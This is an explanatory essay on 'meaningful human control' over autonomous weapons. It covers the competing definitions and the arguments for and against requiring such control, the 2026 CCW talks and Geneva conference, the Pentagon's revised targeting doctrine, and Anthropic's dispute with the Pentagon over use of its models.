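A government's fielding rules bind only its own forces, and the government can waive or rewrite them. A treaty could set a common rule for human control over autonomous weapons. Almost every state that has taken part in the UN talks accepts that people must keep some control. These states disagree about what this means for a particular attack and about whether new law should require such control.

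### What "meaningful human control" means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. It reasoned that a weapon with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to isn't really in control either. Article 36 still argues that the laws of war and basic morality can have no relevance in armed conflict unless people play a meaningful role in decisions about force.

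Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, if a commander would call off an attack because children had come into the street, the drone must also call it off when children appear. Under the *tracing* condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects, and their own responsibility for what it does.

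By this standard, a person can fire a weapon and still lack control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado authorised the shot, but the software's label did not reflect that the aircraft was friendly. A drone without a radio could in principle meet both conditions if its limits were narrow and the commander who launched it understood it well.

The tracking condition is hard to verify for a learned controller. A policy that attacks whatever is on a dirt road can behave perfectly in training and still not track the commander's reasons, because it would also attack a tractor there. Testers would have to change the relevant facts one at a time and check that the drone's behaviour changes with them. Neither of the two conditions sets a threshold, so a court would still have to decide how well a person must understand a weapon.

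The American directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires less than "meaningful human control" does. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase doesn't require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sends drones to hunt tanks in a district for six hours could satisfy it without controlling individual attacks, since nobody knows which vehicle each drone will hit. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", but it at least implies that a person's involvement can be too slight to count.

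### Arguments that better engineering could weaken

One argument for requiring human control by law is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Soldiers can't keep a weapon's effects within the law if they can't foresee those effects.

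Engineers can make a weapon more predictable with proofs, monitors and narrow limits on where and when it operates. Some unpredictability will remain, because an enemy will keep looking for conditions that mislead its target-recognition software. Unpredictability is a reason to ban weapons whose effects their users can't foresee, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every attack.

A second argument is that machines can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Better sensors and training would help here too, except where the deciding facts aren't visible in the image.

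Human control might also prevent escalation, because a person can doubt an alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. However, people have also started wars by mistake. Engineers could build delays into automatic weapons, but they can't test how their weapons will interact with an enemy's. An army that fears being hit first will also be reluctant to add a delay unless its rival does the same, which is a good reason for an agreement between states.

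### Arguments that would survive a perfect recogniser

Better cameras, or even a recogniser that never mislabelled anything, would not be enough to judge whether an attack was proportionate. The law forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If two civilians are standing beside an army truck, whether an attack would be proportionate depends partly on what destroying the truck would achieve. The truck may be carrying shells to a battle, or it may have broken down a week ago.

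A commander could judge proportionality before launch, for example by ordering the drone to attack only if no civilians are visible. But the order goes out of date if the battle ends or a ceasefire begins. Proportionality is therefore a strong argument for short missions and a working abort command, but a weaker one for requiring a human to approve each attack.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. If a drone destroys a bus that its recogniser misclassified as an army truck, the developers didn't intend it, and the commander may have reasonably trusted the test results. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so perhaps nobody has committed one, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

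The gap exists but is smaller than the coalition suggests. A careful pilot who bombs the wrong vehicle may not have committed a crime either, and a state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces whichever weapon they used. A government could also name an officer who answers for each launch. Better logs would help investigators establish what happened, but somebody still has to decide who should answer for it. Adding a human approver doesn't settle that fairly, because someone given ten seconds and a misleading screen may be blamed for other people's decisions.

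The dignity argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, because it cannot understand what a death means. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", NDTV reports. A Vatican representative at the August and September 2026 talks quoted Pope Leo XIV as saying that moral judgement can't be reduced to a machine's calculation, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*.

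Critics reply that an artillery shell also kills people whom the gunner never saw, and that most people care more about their chance of being killed than about whether a human does the killing. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least chose to fire at that place at that moment. People who weigh dignity differently will probably not persuade each other. But the dignity argument applies much more strongly to weapons that target people than to a ship's defences shooting at a missile, which is one reason campaigners treat the two differently.

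### Arguments against a requirement

One objection to requiring human control is that an operator can't judge a dozen missiles that arrive within a minute. A faster display would help only slightly, since the person still has to think. But this objection applies to a rule that someone must approve every shot. A treaty could allow supervised defences against missiles and other equipment, as the American directive already does by exempting some of these defences from senior review. The objection also applies less to a drone chasing a truck, which seldom has to act so quickly.

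Engineers can partly overcome jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. A drone that loses its link could also continue towards a target that a person had already chosen and still comply with a rule that people choose targets. Under a stricter rule that someone must be able to abort the attack until impact, the drone would have to abandon the attack.

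A third objection is that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Russia made this case in September 2026, saying that these weapons have big advantages that can significantly reduce the negative effects of their use. The statement appears without supporting figures in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting that is not an official record.

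Precision doesn't require removing the operator, though. An operator who can only refuse attacks can't add a wrongful strike, however poor their judgement, but they can block justified ones. That risk is serious in missile defence but usually acceptable for an attack drone. Software can also correct people's mistakes without choosing targets. NDTV mentions the idea of software that checks a proposed target against public maps and flags anything odd for a person to review.

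Defenders of autonomy also point out that a machine doesn't take revenge, as soldiers sometimes do. No published comparison has shown that a learned controller makes fewer wrongful strikes than people. If one did, a law that kept the decision with people would lead to more deaths wherever approval wasn't practical. A badly written law could also do harm if officials accepted hurried approval in place of narrow limits on area and time.

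The last objection is that rivals won't comply. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. An autonomous weapon is also harder to inspect than a mine, because a software update could let a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval choose its own targets, with no visible change to the aircraft.

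Engineering cannot make a rival comply with a treaty, but better records could make violations easier to prove if governments agreed to share them. Even without perfect compliance, a treaty can discourage exports and give courts and allies a standard for judging conduct. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any inspection scheme, and no army is known to have used them widely since. That ban was easier to keep, however, because blinding lasers were never as useful as attack drones. A treaty limited to weapons that target people or whose behavior nobody can predict would require armies to give up less, so more of them might comply.

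### What the experts agreed in September 2026

States have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. After three years of work on a draft, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on non-binding elements for a possible instrument on the night of 4–5 September 2026.

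An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded delegations' understanding that the description in the new version covers what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A combat jet that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to be covered even while people choose them, although the Pentagon would call that jet semi-autonomous.

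Delegations also argued over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". OhmyNews reports that the ICRC and five states, including Pakistan and Brazil, wanted the second. They feared that an army could call everyone who matched a profile a specific group, and so keep a weapon that selects targets by profile outside the definition. A profile of khaki shirts, backpacks and long objects, for example, would also fit a farmer carrying tools. They didn't get their wording, but In den Bosch's reading addresses much of their concern. He said that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If the machine picks targets from a category, the weapon stays within the definition. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction. But his reading is only part of the record, and a government could later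 dispute it.

The agreed text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Earlier drafts put judgment first. Egypt objected to the new order because it might let a state claim compliance just by fitting a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted judgment first, while Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea joined the United States in putting control first. Ireland and Norway then secured an extra sentence requiring people to decide what measures the law requires and carry them out, however they exercise control. OhmyNews gives the example of narrowing the area and time in which a drone operates.

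The draft of July 2026 contained four requirements that matter to anyone assessing a learned controller: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) linked them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four, along with references to design, development and ethics, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. According to In den Bosch, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. That could support a demand for test results, but a government could also accept much weaker evidence.

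France listed other gaps at the September preparatory meeting, including legal reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing. The United States agreed that states need more time to decide when and how to review modifications. So the agreed elements do not specify how much retraining should trigger a new review.

### Where states stand

Russia and the United States both accept some role for human control, but neither wants an outside body to define it. In September, Russia called human control important for complying with the law, said each state should choose its own methods, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States praised the agreed text on control and judgement, asked for several more years of expert work, and suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply existing law. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons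 talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

Israel, Russia and the United States had already objected to stricter wording in 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, records that they opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. Austria and Belgium would have preferred to add "meaningful" to the phrase.

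China's position is harder to classify. It told the September meeting that it supports the continued development of rules and wants a next step that everyone can accept. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, acting without human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in killing and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The proposal is usually read as banning only weapons with all five features, so the ban would not cover a drone that can be switched off.

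Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted the experts to continue their discussions. Austria argued against this general approach, saying that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

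The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on targets, area, duration and scale, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene. A simple monitor can enforce several of these limits. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict others.

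Estimates of support for a treaty vary with the date and the question. By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews. In November, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, said more than 100 states were pushing for a new law.

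### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations to complete a binding treaty within a year. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on such a schedule, and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

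The parties told the experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to the conference president (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). In 2028 the experts must recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

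Both descriptions are fair. The earlier mandate was only for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for a complete instrument. But the same states can block it again in 2028, and nothing agreed in Geneva requires an army to change a weapon before then.

Supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start a process. Leaving the CCW would probably produce stricter rules sooner, but without the participation of the countries that make many of the weapons. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks, which it feared would deepen divisions.

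### The revised American targeting doctrine

While the talks went on, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg later reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

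This would replace approval with supervision. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and says that relying on it exclusively raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Both the reply and the disputed passages can be accurate, because the reply describes current practice and the passages concern what the department may do later. A statement about AI also does not cover older automation such as Patriot's automatic mode.

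### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also try to impose a limit by contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, provides language models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. These models process text and images and are not drone controllers. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company permit any lawful use of them, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

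Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Better engineering could therefore answer his argument about reliability, unlike an objection based on dignity.

The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a company must not dictate how it conducts lawful operations. It has a point about who should decide, since voters can't remove a supplier's executives. But no American law bans autonomous weapons, so permission for any lawful use would have covered them.

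Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier. Neither court decided whether the models were reliable enough for a weapon or whether a person must control one.
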